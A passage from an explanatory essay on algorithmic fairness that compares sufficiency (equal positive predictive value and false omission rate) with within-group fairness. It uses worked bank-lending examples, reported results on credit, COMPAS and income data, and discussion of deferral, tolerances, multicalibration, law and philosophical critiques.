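Requiring only equal PPV is milder than requiring sufficiency when the bank's best common PPV is at or above every base rate. No group then has inversions, whereas the best rule under sufficiency usually produces them in all but one or two groups. With the better data on Middle, the bank can accept exactly the people with a 0.9 chance of repaying in Low, Middle and High. All three groups then have a PPV of 0.9, and accuracy stays at 0.847 instead of falling to 0.74 as it does under sufficiency. However, this rule disadvantages refused applicants in Middle, 33% of whom would have repaid, compared with 10% of those refused in Low and High.

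Equal PPV is the harsher requirement when the best common PPV is below some group's base rate. This is most likely when that group is small and has a high base rate, and when the bank profits even from fairly weak applicants. Suppose A has 10,000 applicants and B has 1,000, and the bank gains or loses one unit per loan.

| Rule | PPV | Whom the bank refuses in B | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
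| Cut-off at 0.5, no requirement | 0.66 in A, 0.79 in B | All 200 at 0.2 | 2,060 |
| Best rule under equal PPV | 0.66 | 42 of the 500 at 0.9 | 1,907 |
| Best rule under equal PPV without inversions | 0.67 | Nobody | 1,797 |
| Sufficiency | Just above 0.67 | A few people, mostly at 0.2 | Almost 1,797 |

The bank can lend to 714 more people at 0.6 in A if it refuses 42 of the best applicants in B. Sufficiency rules this out because the two groups' FORs cannot match at a PPV of 0.66. The requirement to equalise the FOR causes most inversions under sufficiency, but here it protects the top scorers in B.

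But under equal PPV, the bank refuses them only because doing so is profitable. As long as every group has some people who score above the highest base rate, the bank can equalise the PPVs with threshold rules alone. A regulator could therefore both require equal PPVs and forbid inversions, which would cost this bank 6% of its profit. Under sufficiency, the same ban would leave the bank only the pairs, if any, where the boundaries of all the groups meet.

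## How large the effect is in credit, criminal justice and income data

The examples so far use invented populations, and a small change to those populations can determine whether sufficiency reduces accuracy a little, reduces it a lot or is impossible to achieve. Benger and Ligett tested sufficiency on three real datasets with two groups in each. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points in credit data, 0.7 points in criminal justice data and 0.2 points in income data.

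### How the algorithm finds the best rule

The algorithm needs only the group sizes, each group's calibrated scores and the share of the group with each score, and it does not retrain the model that produced the scores. The best pair of PPV and FOR is always on the edge of the common set, so the algorithm follows this edge from end to end.

For groups A and B, the edge runs from a PPV of 0.67 to 0.883. The algorithm first splits this range wherever either group's boundary formula changes, which happens only at 0.788, where B's boundary stops being flat. It then finds where the boundaries cross by setting the two formulas equal. This gives a quadratic equation, so the boundaries cross at most twice in each part. Above 0.788, the solutions are 0.60 and 0.83, and only 0.83 is in the range.

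This leaves three stretches, and within each stretch one group always has the higher boundary. The expected loss along a stretch has at most two turning points, which the algorithm finds by solving another quadratic. The algorithm then only has to compare the loss at these points and at the ends of the stretches.

| PPV | FOR | Group with the higher boundary | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
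| 0.670 | 0.250 | A | 69.3% |
| 0.788 | 0.362 | A | 70.4% |
| 0.830 | 0.370 | Both (crossing) | 70.8% |
| 0.883 | 0.430 | B | 65.3% |

The only turning point, near 0.672, is a low point for accuracy, so the algorithm settles on the crossing. (The first and last rows are limits that the bank can approach but not reach.)

The last step turns the best pair into a chance of acceptance for each score. In a group that could reach a higher PPV at its selection rate, the bank again mixes accepting from the top with ignoring the scores. It follows the top-down rule with probability

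w = (required PPV − base rate) / (best possible PPV − base rate).

At the crossing, w is 1 in both A and B. In Low, with a required PPV of 0.74, it was 0.44/0.6, or 73%.

### Three datasets

The credit data come from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. According to Responsibly's *Demo*, a guide to a fairness software package, the data summarise the 2003 credit scores of 174,047 people in four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white. People count as defaulters if, for example, they were at least 90 days late on an account. The raw scores, from 0 to 100, are not calibrated by group. At the lowest score, 5.2% of Asian people avoid default, compared with 0.3% of black people. Benger and Ligett therefore replace each raw score with the share of people in the same group and score bin who did not default. They compare only white and black people.

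The criminal justice analysis uses ProPublica's COMPAS data on white and black defendants. It assigns each of the ten COMPAS scores the reoffending rate of everyone who received it, regardless of race. The resulting scores are calibrated by group only if a given COMPAS score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, which is roughly true.

The income data are census records from California, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups are men and women. Benger and Ligett train a logistic regression model, sort its predictions into 100 bins per group, and use the share of high earners in each bin as the score. They repeat this with 100 random splits of the data, each time testing the rule on the 20% of people they held back.

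The baseline in each dataset is a shared cut-off of 0.5. When a cell has two values, the first is for white people or men.

| | Credit | COMPAS | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, baseline | 88.19% | 66.29% | 81.90% |
| Accuracy, sufficiency | 86.76% | 65.63% | 81.67% |
| PPV, baseline | 0.910 / 0.785 | 0.661 / 0.681 | 0.796 / 0.760 |
| PPV, sufficiency | 0.912 | 0.645 | 0.776 / 0.777 |
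| FOR, baseline | 0.198 / 0.129 | 0.327 / 0.362 | 0.173 / 0.140 |
| FOR, sufficiency | 0.235 | 0.335 | 0.155 / 0.155 |

In the credit data, the best rule under sufficiency is a threshold rule for black people, but no threshold rule gives white people the same predictive values. In the COMPAS data, the best rule under sufficiency detains black defendants who score 5 or more. No threshold gives white defendants the same predictive values, though a threshold of 6 comes close.

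Only the income study tests the rule on outcomes that were not used to build it. In that test, the average gap between men and women fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percentage points for the positive predictive value (PPV) and from 3.3 to 0.4 points for the false omission rate (FOR). The true loss of accuracy may differ slightly from 0.2 points, because the baseline uses the model's raw predictions and the fair rule uses the recalibrated scores.

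Benger and Ligett conclude that their method can achieve fairness "with only a small loss in accuracy". This is true of the totals, but they don't show the large changes for one of the groups.

### Larger gaps between the groups

The published credit figures imply base rates of about 76% for white people and 34% for black people, who make up about 12% of the two groups combined. The accounting identity then gives the selection rates. The same method works for COMPAS.

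| | Baseline | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White people accepted for credit | 79% | 77% |
| Black people accepted for credit | 32% | 15% |
| White defendants detained | 24% | 23% |
| Black defendants detained | 47% | 58% |

Requiring sufficiency halves the bank's lending to black people. The bank accepts about 41% of black people who would repay, down from 74%. Accuracy falls from about 84% to 79% for black people and from 89% to 88% for white people. Black people are an eighth of the population but account for almost half of the total loss in accuracy.

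In the income data, the share of men with a positive prediction rises by about three percentage points, and the share of women falls by about two and a half. In all three datasets, then, sufficiency widens the gap between the groups' selection rates. Subtracting one group's accounting identity from the other's gives the size of this gap under sufficiency:

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates / (PPV − FOR).

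Unless prediction is perfect, PPV − FOR is less than 1, so the selection rates must differ by more than the base rates. In the credit data, a 42-point difference in base rates becomes a 62-point difference in lending rates.

Benger and Ligett also search for the rule that satisfies sufficiency while keeping the groups' error rates as close as possible. This rule is nearly as accurate as the most accurate rule under sufficiency, at 86.59% for credit and 65.26% for COMPAS, but it reduces their measure of the difference in error rates by only about 2% in the COMPAS data and less than 1% in the credit data. In the credit data it also lowers the share of black people accepted from 15% to 11%.

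### How many people does the rule pass over?

None of the three studies counts inversions, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of the sacrifice. In the credit data, the lender gives up about 4 repayers per 1,000 white people. In the COMPAS data, the court gives up detaining between 4 and 5 people who go on to reoffend per 1,000 white defendants. In Low, the sacrifice was 13 per 1,000.

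The sacrifice can be at most half the loss of accuracy. Each repayer the bank gives up means two more mistakes, since it refuses one more repayer and lends to one more defaulter. In the income data, this limits the sacrifice to roughly 1 per 1,000 people.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how many people the bank passes over. If the bank swapped applicants with a 0.51 chance of repaying for applicants with a 0.49 chance, it would pass over 50 people for each repayer it lost, on average. With Benger and Ligett's mixture, the bank passes over about 6 per 1,000 white people in the credit data, and even the best white applicant has almost a 1% chance of refusal. In the COMPAS data, the court using the mixture releases about 13 per 1,000 white defendants from the top of the risk range and detains as many lower-risk defendants instead. The sacrifice is similar in the two datasets, but COMPAS separates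 people by risk less well, so each swap changes the positive predictive value less and the court needs more swaps.

These estimates depend on how the researchers set up the data. In another version of the COMPAS analysis, Benger and Ligett compare white defendants with all others and use a fifth of the data to estimate the reoffending rate for each score. The best rule is then very close to a plain cut-off, at 7 for white defendants and 6 for the rest, which leaves almost no inversions. Accuracy falls from 68.1% to 67.7%. The cut-off is still lower for the group with the higher base rate.

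### When the scores are slightly wrong

The algorithm assumes perfect calibration, which real scores never have. If every score is within e of the true rate, the bank's calculation of the PPV is also wrong by at most e, because the PPV is an average of the accepted people's scores. The calculation could be too high by e in one group and too low by e in the other, so PPVs that the bank calculates as equal can differ by up to 2e. The same limit applies to the FOR. If scores can be wrong by 5 percentage points, the bank may believe it has satisfied sufficiency while the PPVs differ by 10 points.

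Benger and Ligett tested this on an invented population of two groups. They added random errors to the scores, with the largest error ranging from 1 to 10 points, and repeated each test 100 times. The gaps were usually far below the limit, and accuracy stayed close to the best possible 72.4%. But random errors partly cancel out when the bank averages over many scores. If a model overestimates everyone in one group and underestimates everyone in the other, the errors don't cancel out, and the gaps can reach the limit.

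In a second test, the income scores were estimated from smaller and smaller parts of the calibration data. With at least a tenth of the data, the gaps between groups in positive predictive value and false omission rate typically stayed below one percentage point, and accuracy was less than one point below the baseline. With less data, the gaps grew, which is a problem for small groups.

### More than two groups

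Benger and Ligett call the extension to more groups straightforward, and the credit data, which cover four groups, could be used to test this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses all four groups to compare other fairness requirements, but does not include sufficiency. A lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default earns 99.3% of the maximum profit with a shared cut-off, 92.8% when it equalises the share of non-defaulters who qualify for loans, 80.2% when it equalises both error rates, and 69.8% when it equalises selection rates.

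In each of the four groups, the non-default rate is at most 5.2% at the lowest score and at least 99% at the highest, so every pair of groups has a common solution. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether all four have one. Grazioso and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, to their knowledge, research had covered sufficiency only in "binary scenarios". The closest test on real data is Jiang and Dobriban's, which uses five groups and allows gaps.

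Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm for equal PPV on two simulated populations. Each person has a measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 1 for people with the outcome and on −1 for people without it. The first population has three groups, with base rates of 20%, 30% and 60%. The second has five, with base rates of 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%. In both, the algorithm narrowed the PPV gaps with little loss of accuracy.

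In both populations, some rule satisfies sufficiency for any two of the groups, but no rule satisfies it for all of them. A rule for all the groups would need a PPV of at least 60% and a FOR of at most 20%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, the best way to reach a PPV of 60% is to accept the top 22%. These people include 44% of those with the outcome and 13% of those without it, which leaves a FOR of 21.5%. In the group with a base rate of 40%, the lowest possible FOR is 23%.

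A common solution requires the difference between PPV and FOR to be at least as large as the range of base rates, which is 40 points here. In Benger and Ligett's best rules, this difference is 68 points for credit, 62 for income and only 31 for COMPAS. So for the same range of base rates, sufficiency across many groups is much more likely to be impossible with scores like those from COMPAS than with credit scores.

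## Ways to loosen the requirement and what each gives up

No rule gives Low, Middle and High the same PPV and the same FOR, because 90% of Middle applicants score 0.5. A bank can leave some applicants undecided, let predictive values differ between groups, collect better information about Middle, or accept calibrated scores without requiring equal predictive values for its decisions. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants.

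### Leaving some applicants undecided

Canetti and colleagues give each group two cut-offs. The bank accepts everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one and defers on the people in between, passing them to someone else, such as a loan officer. Sufficiency then applies only to the people the bank accepts or refuses.

Deferral helps because it adds a third term to the accounting identity:

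base rate = accepted share × PPV + refused share × FOR + deferred share × D,

where D is the share of deferred people who have the predicted outcome. In Middle, the bank can defer on all 900 people at 0.5, accept the 50 at 0.9 and refuse the 50 at 0.1. The identity becomes 0.5 = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, with a PPV of 0.9 and a FOR of 0.1. Low and High get the same values from a plain cut-off at 0.5, so all three groups match without any inversions. But the bank leaves 90% of Middle undecided and nobody in the other two groups.

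If the bank defers only in Middle, it cannot do much better, because it has to defer on more than 800 people even if it allows inversions in Low and High. It could defer on fewer people by choosing them from Low, where just over 470 of the 750 applicants at 0.1 would be enough. Removing them raises the base rate of the remaining Low applicants to 0.478, which lets the bank match Middle's FOR. But the bank would be deferring on people it is nearly sure about, and it would also have to refuse almost everyone else in Low and accept almost everyone in High.

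Canetti and colleagues prove that two cut-offs per group can always equalise both the PPV and the FOR if the same scores occur in every group. Their procedure starts with the cut-offs that equalise the PPV alone and those that equalise the FOR alone. In some group these may overlap, so that the bank would have to both accept and refuse the same people. The procedure then moves that group's cut-offs apart until the overlap is gone, which can only raise the PPV and lower the FOR, and moves the other groups' cut-offs outwards to match. Each round removes at least one overlap, so the procedure ends.

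The method was tested on the COMPAS scores of 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants. Without using lotteries, it made both the PPV and the FOR approximately equal between the two groups while deferring on fewer than 20% of defendants. The resulting cut-offs were much stricter for black defendants.

A second method also equalises the error rates among the people who get a decision. It defers decisions on people at each score until those remaining in every group have the same distribution of scores. Their base rates are then equal too, so the impossibility results no longer apply to them, and any shared cut-off gives all groups the same four rates.

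| Whom the court defers on | Share of all defendants |
| --- | --- |
| Black defendants only | About 36% |
| White defendants only | About 25% |
| The same share of each group | About 25% |

With two cut-offs, the court defers on people with mid-range scores, so nobody is passed over for someone with a lower score. The second method defers mostly on people with very high or very low scores, whose predictions are the most certain. If deferred defendants wait in jail for a hearing, a low-risk defendant may wait while a riskier one from the same group goes home, which is effectively an inversion.

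Someone still has to decide the deferred cases. If the loan officer knows no more about Middle's applicants than the model does, the final decisions cannot satisfy sufficiency, since no yes-or-no rule based on these scores does. Canetti and colleagues likewise note that their second method cannot equalise all four rates for the process as a whole. They also warn that deferral brings its own burdens, such as invasive medical tests or a delayed loan, which may hurt poorer applicants most, even those very likely to repay.

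*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes two ways to limit deferral. A decision maker can cap the share of people deferred and minimise errors, or cap errors and minimise deferrals. But both caps apply to the whole population, so a 30% cap on deferrals would still let the bank defer on 90% of Middle.

### A third kind of decision

The bank could instead offer a third product, such as a small loan with a guarantor. Sufficiency then requires people in each category to have the same repayment rate in every group. If the bank gives the small loan to Middle's 900 applicants at 0.5, the numbers are the same as with deferral. Nobody in Low or High receives one, so there is no other group to compare with Middle.

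The decision is now final, which spares applicants the wait, but only members of Middle have to settle for small loans. The result also depends on whether an auditor counts those loans as acceptances. If so, Middle's PPV drops to 0.52, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. Grazioso and colleagues point out that many decisions have more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers or hospital triage levels, and that merging categories can hide disparities, although here it exposes one.

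A bank could go further and set different loan terms for every score. Each score would then be its own category, and sufficiency would require only calibration by group.

### Allowing a gap

The bank could let predictive values differ somewhat between groups, but a tolerance of 5 or 10 percentage points would still leave it without a rule. High's PPV is always above its base rate of 0.7, and Low's FOR is always below its base rate of 0.3. If the bank accepts the 50 people at 0.9 in Middle and 450 of the 900 at 0.5, Middle has a PPV of 0.54 and a FOR of 0.46, both 16 points away from those limits. More loans in Middle would lower its PPV, and fewer would raise its FOR, so at least one gap is always more than 16 points.

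A tolerance just above 16 points is not much use either. The bank has to refuse almost everyone in Low and accept almost everyone in High, which gives an accuracy of about 65%, compared with 78% for a shared cut-off. It also still needs inversions, because the few people it accepts in Low can have a PPV of only about 0.7. They must therefore include some at 0.1, while the bank refuses nearly all of the 250 at 0.9.

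A slightly larger tolerance can remove the inversions. For example, the bank could lend only to people with a 0.9 probability of repaying. The PPV would then be 0.9 in every group, and only the FOR would differ.

| Largest FOR gap | Loans in Low (250 people at 0.9) | Loans in High (750 people at 0.9) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 points | 2 | 667 | 69% |
| 25 points | 106 | 702 | 73% |
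| 30 points | 168 | 723 | 75% |
| 38 points | 250 | 750 | 78% |

The last row shows the plain cut-off. In the other rows, the bank turns down good applicants in Low and High so that its refusals there are more like those in Middle.

Several methods search for rules with small gaps between groups. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, require the lowest group's PPV to be at least a set fraction of the highest, such as 80%. This requirement is awkward to work with because the PPV's denominator, the number of people accepted, changes with the rule. A fixed minimum is simpler. For example, a PPV of at least 0.6 means that the number of repayers accepted must be at least 0.6 times the total number of people accepted. Their algorithm therefore divides the possible PPVs into overlapping bands, finds the most accurate rule for each band that keeps every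 group's PPV within it, and picks the best of these rules. With a required fraction of 80% and a precision of 0.01, this takes at most 80 runs. If the FOR must match as well, the algorithm has to try combinations of bands, which raises the number of runs to several thousand.

A fraction that compares the lowest group's value with the highest can change depending on which of two equivalent measures the bank uses. In the example with gaps of 16 points, the lowest PPV is 77% of the highest (0.54 against 0.70), but the lowest FOR is only 65% of the highest (0.30 against 0.46). If the bank instead measured the share of refused people who would have defaulted, which contains the same information as the FOR, the fraction would be 77%.

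*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a software toolkit that looks for one cut-off per group. If no combination of cut-offs meets the requirement, it returns the one that comes closest. Because every group gets an ordinary threshold rule, the method never creates inversions. For Low, Middle and High, it would have to leave a gap of about 38 points in either the PPV or the FOR. The search also slows sharply as groups are added. In a test that equalised selection rates on census data, it took less than a second for four groups and 43 seconds for five.

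Jiang and Dobriban require every group's value to lie within half the tolerance of a common centre, and they try different centres. In their results, limiting some gaps between groups widened others. When they aimed for gaps of at most 5 points in selection rates, both error rates and PPV, but did not constrain FOR, the FOR gap grew from 3 to 15 points in the COMPAS data and from 8 to 23 points across five groups in census data. When they instead constrained PPV, FOR and false negative rates in the census data, allowing gaps of 10 points, the gap in selection rates grew from 24 to 48 points and the gap in false positive rates from 9 to 57 points.

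Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and theory offers little guidance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows that in the COMPAS data, the difference in PPV between black defendants and everyone else is a certified violation at a tolerance of one percentage point, but that other tolerances lead to different conclusions.

### Better information about the least predictable group

All these options leave Middle's scores unchanged. With better data, the bank could split the people at 0.5 into likely repayers and likely defaulters. The three groups have a common solution if more than half of Middle's members score 0.9 or 0.1. If the new data move all 900 people to these scores, half to each, a plain cut-off gives every group a PPV of 0.9 and a FOR of 0.1, with 90% accuracy and no inversions.

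Weaker information about everyone can also be enough. If it raises the scores of half of the 900 people and lowers the scores of the other half by the same amount, a common solution appears only once the scores reach about 0.68 and 0.32.

Sufficiency gives the bank a stronger reason to collect such data. In one version of Middle, 400 people still score 0.5 and 300 are at each extreme. Moving those 400 to 0.9 or 0.1 raises overall accuracy from 84.7% to 90% if the bank just uses a cut-off, and from 74% to 90% if it has to satisfy sufficiency. That is 160 more correct decisions without the requirement and 480 with it. If the bank gains or loses one unit per loan, it should be willing to pay up to 0.4 units for the information on each of those 400 people without the requirement, and up to 1.2 units with it. The information is worth more under sufficiency because it also lets the bank stop making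 deliberately bad decisions in Low and High.

The necessary information may not exist. Delaney and colleagues call a lack of data about particular groups a major driver of unfairness, and say it also makes the problem hard to detect or fix. If Middle's scores are vague because the bank has few records of similar borrowers, more records will help. If repayment in Middle depends mostly on later events, such as illness or job loss, the bank can't learn about them from any application form.

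Gathering more information also burdens the applicants. Canetti and colleagues' examples of burdensome deferrals include further hearings and investigations that carry a stigma, and these are ways of gathering information. To sharpen Middle's scores, a bank has to ask people in Middle more questions than it asks anyone else, and those whose scores end up at 0.1 lose whatever chance of a loan they had.

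### Calibrated scores and one cut-off

The bank can also give up equal predictive values in its decisions, while keeping its scores calibrated by group and applying the same cut-off to everyone. With a cut-off just above 0.5, all three groups have a PPV of 0.9, but the FOR is 0.48 in Middle and 0.1 in the other two. With a cut-off just below 0.5, all three have a FOR of 0.1, but the PPV is 0.52 in Middle and 0.9 in the other two. Either way, accuracy is 78%, there are no inversions, and people with the same score get the same decision whatever their group.

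With the lower cut-off, the bank loses a common meaning of "accepted". An investor who buys its loans and sees only the decisions would have to expect far more defaults from Middle. Canetti and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information that differs between groups, so that group membership, which was irrelevant given the score, becomes relevant again after the cut-off is applied.

Multicalibration strengthens the guarantee by extending it to many overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the actual rate differs from the score, corrects the score for those people, and repeats until no noticeable differences remain.

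Multicalibration can reveal information that coarser scores hide. Suppose that half of the 900 Middle applicants who score 0.5 own their homes and have an 80% chance of repaying, while the other half rent and have a 20% chance. The score of 0.5 is calibrated for Middle as a whole but not for its homeowners. If the collection of subgroups includes homeowners and renters within each group, multicalibration requires the model to give them different scores. Middle's scores are then spread widely enough for the three groups to have a common solution.

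But the bank would still have to look for that solution. A cut-off at 0.5 now gives Middle a PPV of 0.81 and a FOR of 0.19, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 in Low and High, because multicalibration does not give the groups the same mix of scores on each side of the cut-off. Benger and Ligett therefore mention multicalibration only as one way to obtain the scores that their algorithm turns into decisions. If no one can know more about the 900 applicants than their score of 0.5, the original scores are already multicalibrated and no sufficient rule exists.

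### What a sufficient rule needs in practice

Where a sufficient rule exists, the bank usually has to know every new applicant's group, because it applies a different rule to each group. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit can work without this information by using a second model to guess people's groups. It tunes a separate cut-off for each guessed group so that the results are fair for the true groups. The true labels can be unreliable too. In the team's experiments, other people had assigned the labels for gender, race and religion, and these labels may not match how the people concerned see themselves.

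The rule often needs a lottery as well, which is hard to justify to the person who loses. Jiang and Dobriban note that their lotteries can affect anyone in a group and suggest designing ones that affect only some of its members. That would change who is exposed to chance, but often not how many good applicants the bank must refuse. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that people can demand a clear enough explanation of an automated decision to contest it. The bank could explain its lottery, but an applicant at 0.9 who lost would find nothing in her own file to dispute.

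The law also restricts group-specific rules. Since 1991, the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests. In US credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on similar grounds but allows special programmes for disadvantaged groups. A federal rule in effect since July 2026 practically ends these programmes for commercial lenders, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an article by the consumer law organisation NCLC. The rule also removes liability under the Act for neutral practices with unequal effects, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree. EU law permits less favourable treatment on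 a protected ground only under express exceptions, as Grazioso and colleagues explain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. Such data include ethnic origin but not sex or age. Article 4a provides a legal basis for using the data but not for separate cut-offs. It also requires the data to be deleted once the bias is corrected, whereas a bank with a sufficient rule needs each new applicant's group for as long as it uses the rule.

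## Which kind of fairness should give way

The law restricts separate rules for each group, but it does not settle whether a bank should want them. A bank that cannot achieve both sufficiency and within-group fairness must decide which matters more.

### The complaint of the passed-over applicant

An applicant in Low with a score of 0.9 who loses out to someone in Low with a score of 0.1 can complain that, by the bank's own estimate, she is nine times as likely to repay. Because both applicants belong to the same group, the bank cannot justify its choice by pointing to a history of discrimination against one group or the needs of another. Joseph and colleagues' rule, that a worse candidate should never have a better chance than a better one, captures part of this complaint.

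The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones, which are about the treatment itself. The applicant in Low has both. If the bank cancelled the 50 loans to people at 0.1 and gave them to nobody else, the inversions would be gone, but the bank would still be refusing 550 people from whom it expects to profit. Within-group fairness covers only the comparative complaint, so it understates what these applicants lose.

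Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) starts from a related idea, that a decision maker should treat similar people similarly. Two people's chances of acceptance may differ by no more than the distance between them, on some measure of how different they are for the purpose at hand. If that distance is the difference in their scores, the bank's lottery passes the test within Low, where the chances at scores of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 24 percentage points and the scores by 80. An ordinary cut-off at 0.5 fails if one applicant scores 0.51 and another 0.49, because their chances differ by 100 percentage points and their scores by only 2.

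This principle does not favour higher scorers. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* points out that if a rule treats similar people similarly, so does the rule that reverses all its decisions. Inversions therefore don't in themselves violate the principle. Unless belonging to different groups makes people dissimilar, the bank's lottery does violate it, because people at 0.9 have a 27% chance of a loan in Low and a 98% chance in High.

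### How much weight the scores can bear

The applicant's complaint is only as strong as the scores are accurate. A model that predicts new arrests may rank two defendants wrongly if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of committing a new offence and lives where the police detect three quarters of offences, while another has a 50% chance and lives where they detect a quarter. Their chances of arrest are 22.5% and 12.5%, so the defendant more likely to offend gets the lower score, even if both belong to the same ethnic group.

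Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-Group Fairness*, assume that historical bias affects comparisons between groups but not between members of the same group. They call this assumption "not too absurd" and say it needs more debate. If bias lowers every score in a group by the same amount, the ranking within the group is still right, so the complaint of unfairness within the group is still valid. The example of the two neighbourhoods shows how the assumption can fail.

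Biased records are no reason to prefer sufficiency, however, because the PPV and the FOR are calculated from the same records. If arrests are a poor guide to offences, PPVs can be equal for arrests but unequal for offences. The inversions don't correct the ranking either, because a lottery releases some high scorers at random, whether or not their scores are too high.

Another doubt is that within-group fairness treats all inversions alike. Passing over someone at 0.51 for someone at 0.49 violates it just as much as passing over someone at 0.9 for someone at 0.1, although few models are accurate enough to tell the first two people apart. That is a good reason to ignore tiny inversions, but sufficiency can require large ones. In the credit data, a white person passed over under Benger and Ligett's mixture loses out to someone who is, on average, about 70 percentage points less likely to repay.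 The corresponding difference in risk in the COMPAS data is about 35 points. Choosing people with closer scores would mean passing over more people.

The bank might also defend the lottery. Lotteries are a respectable way to distribute scarce goods such as school places, and in this one a higher scorer has at least as good a chance as a lower scorer from the same group. But loans become scarce in Low only because the bank has to match predictive values that it can reach in Middle.

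### What a decision tells other people

The case for equal predictive value is strongest for people who see a decision but not the score behind it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the idea as requiring a positive prediction to have the same evidential value whichever group a person belongs to. Suppose a landlord knows that an applicant for a flat has obtained a loan. If borrowers from one group default more often than borrowers from another, the landlord has a reason to ask about the applicant's group. Equal default rates among borrowers remove that reason. Equal FORs do the same for people the bank refuses, because a refusal then counts equally against members of every group.

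Benger and Ligett also find sufficiency appealing because it is compatible with accuracy, whereas equal selection rates and equal error rates generally require sacrificing some accuracy. Sufficiency is compatible with accuracy for scores, since the most accurate scores are calibrated in every group, but this is not generally true for yes-or-no decisions, as the losses in their own experiments show.

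Unequal predictive values can also look like evidence of a double standard. If a lender demands more of one group, the borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more often. Economists therefore look for discrimination by comparing success rates among the people accepted, which they call an outcome test. In a 2017 study of police searches, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel explained why this test can mislead, a problem known as infra-marginality. The standard applied to a group determines what happens to people at the margin, who are only just accepted. But the success rate also includes everyone well above the margin, and groups differ in how many such people they have.

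With the shared cut-off of 0.5, 66% of borrowers in group A repay, compared with 79% in group B. The bank would appear to favour A under an outcome test, although it applies one standard to everyone. In the credit data, a lender with a shared cut-off would appear to favour black applicants under the same test, because 79% of black borrowers avoid default, compared with 91% of white borrowers.

The test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose the bank lends to everyone at 0.9 in both groups and to all 300 people at 0.6 in B, but to only 60 of the 400 people at 0.6 in A. The PPV is then 78.75% in both groups. The double standard would show up in the FORs, since 36% of the people the bank refuses in A would have repaid, compared with 20% in B.

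But even full sufficiency allows a double standard. Under the bank's lottery, people in High with a 10% chance of repaying are more likely to get a loan than people in Low with a 90% chance.

Because of infra-marginality, unequal predictive values are poor evidence of bias, but they may still be harmful, since they give the landlord a reason to ask about the applicant's group. The landlord lacks information, however, and the bank could provide it by disclosing the score, without changing who gets a loan as sufficiency does.

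*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more practical way to choose, by matching the criterion to the kind of decision. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. For a clinical score that a physician reads before applying a single threshold, it recommends calibration. None of these examples calls for equal predictive values after the threshold.

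### Coins, films and judges

Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria of fairness, including equal PPV and equal FOR, and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a fair prediction. In his example, each person holds a coin with a known bias and stands in one of two rooms. A forecaster predicts heads for everyone whose coin is more likely than not to land heads. Suppose each room contains 200 people.

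| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins more likely to land heads | 120, with a 75% chance | 100, with a 60% chance |
| Other coins | 80, with a 12.5% chance | 100, with a 40% chance |
| Expected heads | 100 | 100 |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |

The forecaster ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, yet both predictive values differ between the rooms. The most accurate way to equalise them is to lower room A's values to match room B's. To do this, the forecaster would have to predict tails for 44 of the 120 people in room A whose coins have a 75% chance of heads, and heads for 24 of the 80 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. This problem arises even though both rooms have the same base rate of heads.

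Hedden allows that unequal predictive values may be some evidence of unfairness, but he denies that they are unfair in themselves. He is mainly concerned with predictions and stresses that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. A bank might therefore still owe its applicants equal predictive values for some other reason. But the idea that a decision should mean the same for everyone is not a good enough reason, because by that standard the coin forecaster would be unfair too.

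Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi reply that people differ from coins in a way that matters morally (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). A coin's bias is a fact about that coin, whereas a credit score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. They conclude that a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. This weakens Hedden's step from coins to loans, but it gives no reason to put sufficiency ahead of within-group fairness, because the scores of the applicant who gets the loan and the one who doesn't depend equally on other people's records.

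Calibration, the one criterion Hedden does not reject, also has critics. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects to the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. In one of her examples, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8, which should correspond to an 80% chance of the outcome. Among people with this score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, but only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women do. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such figures the reference class problem.

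We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right class for her, and Hu points out that defenders of calibration assume this without arguing for it. Adding more groups does not fully solve the problem, because an imperfect model's scores will always be miscalibrated for a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

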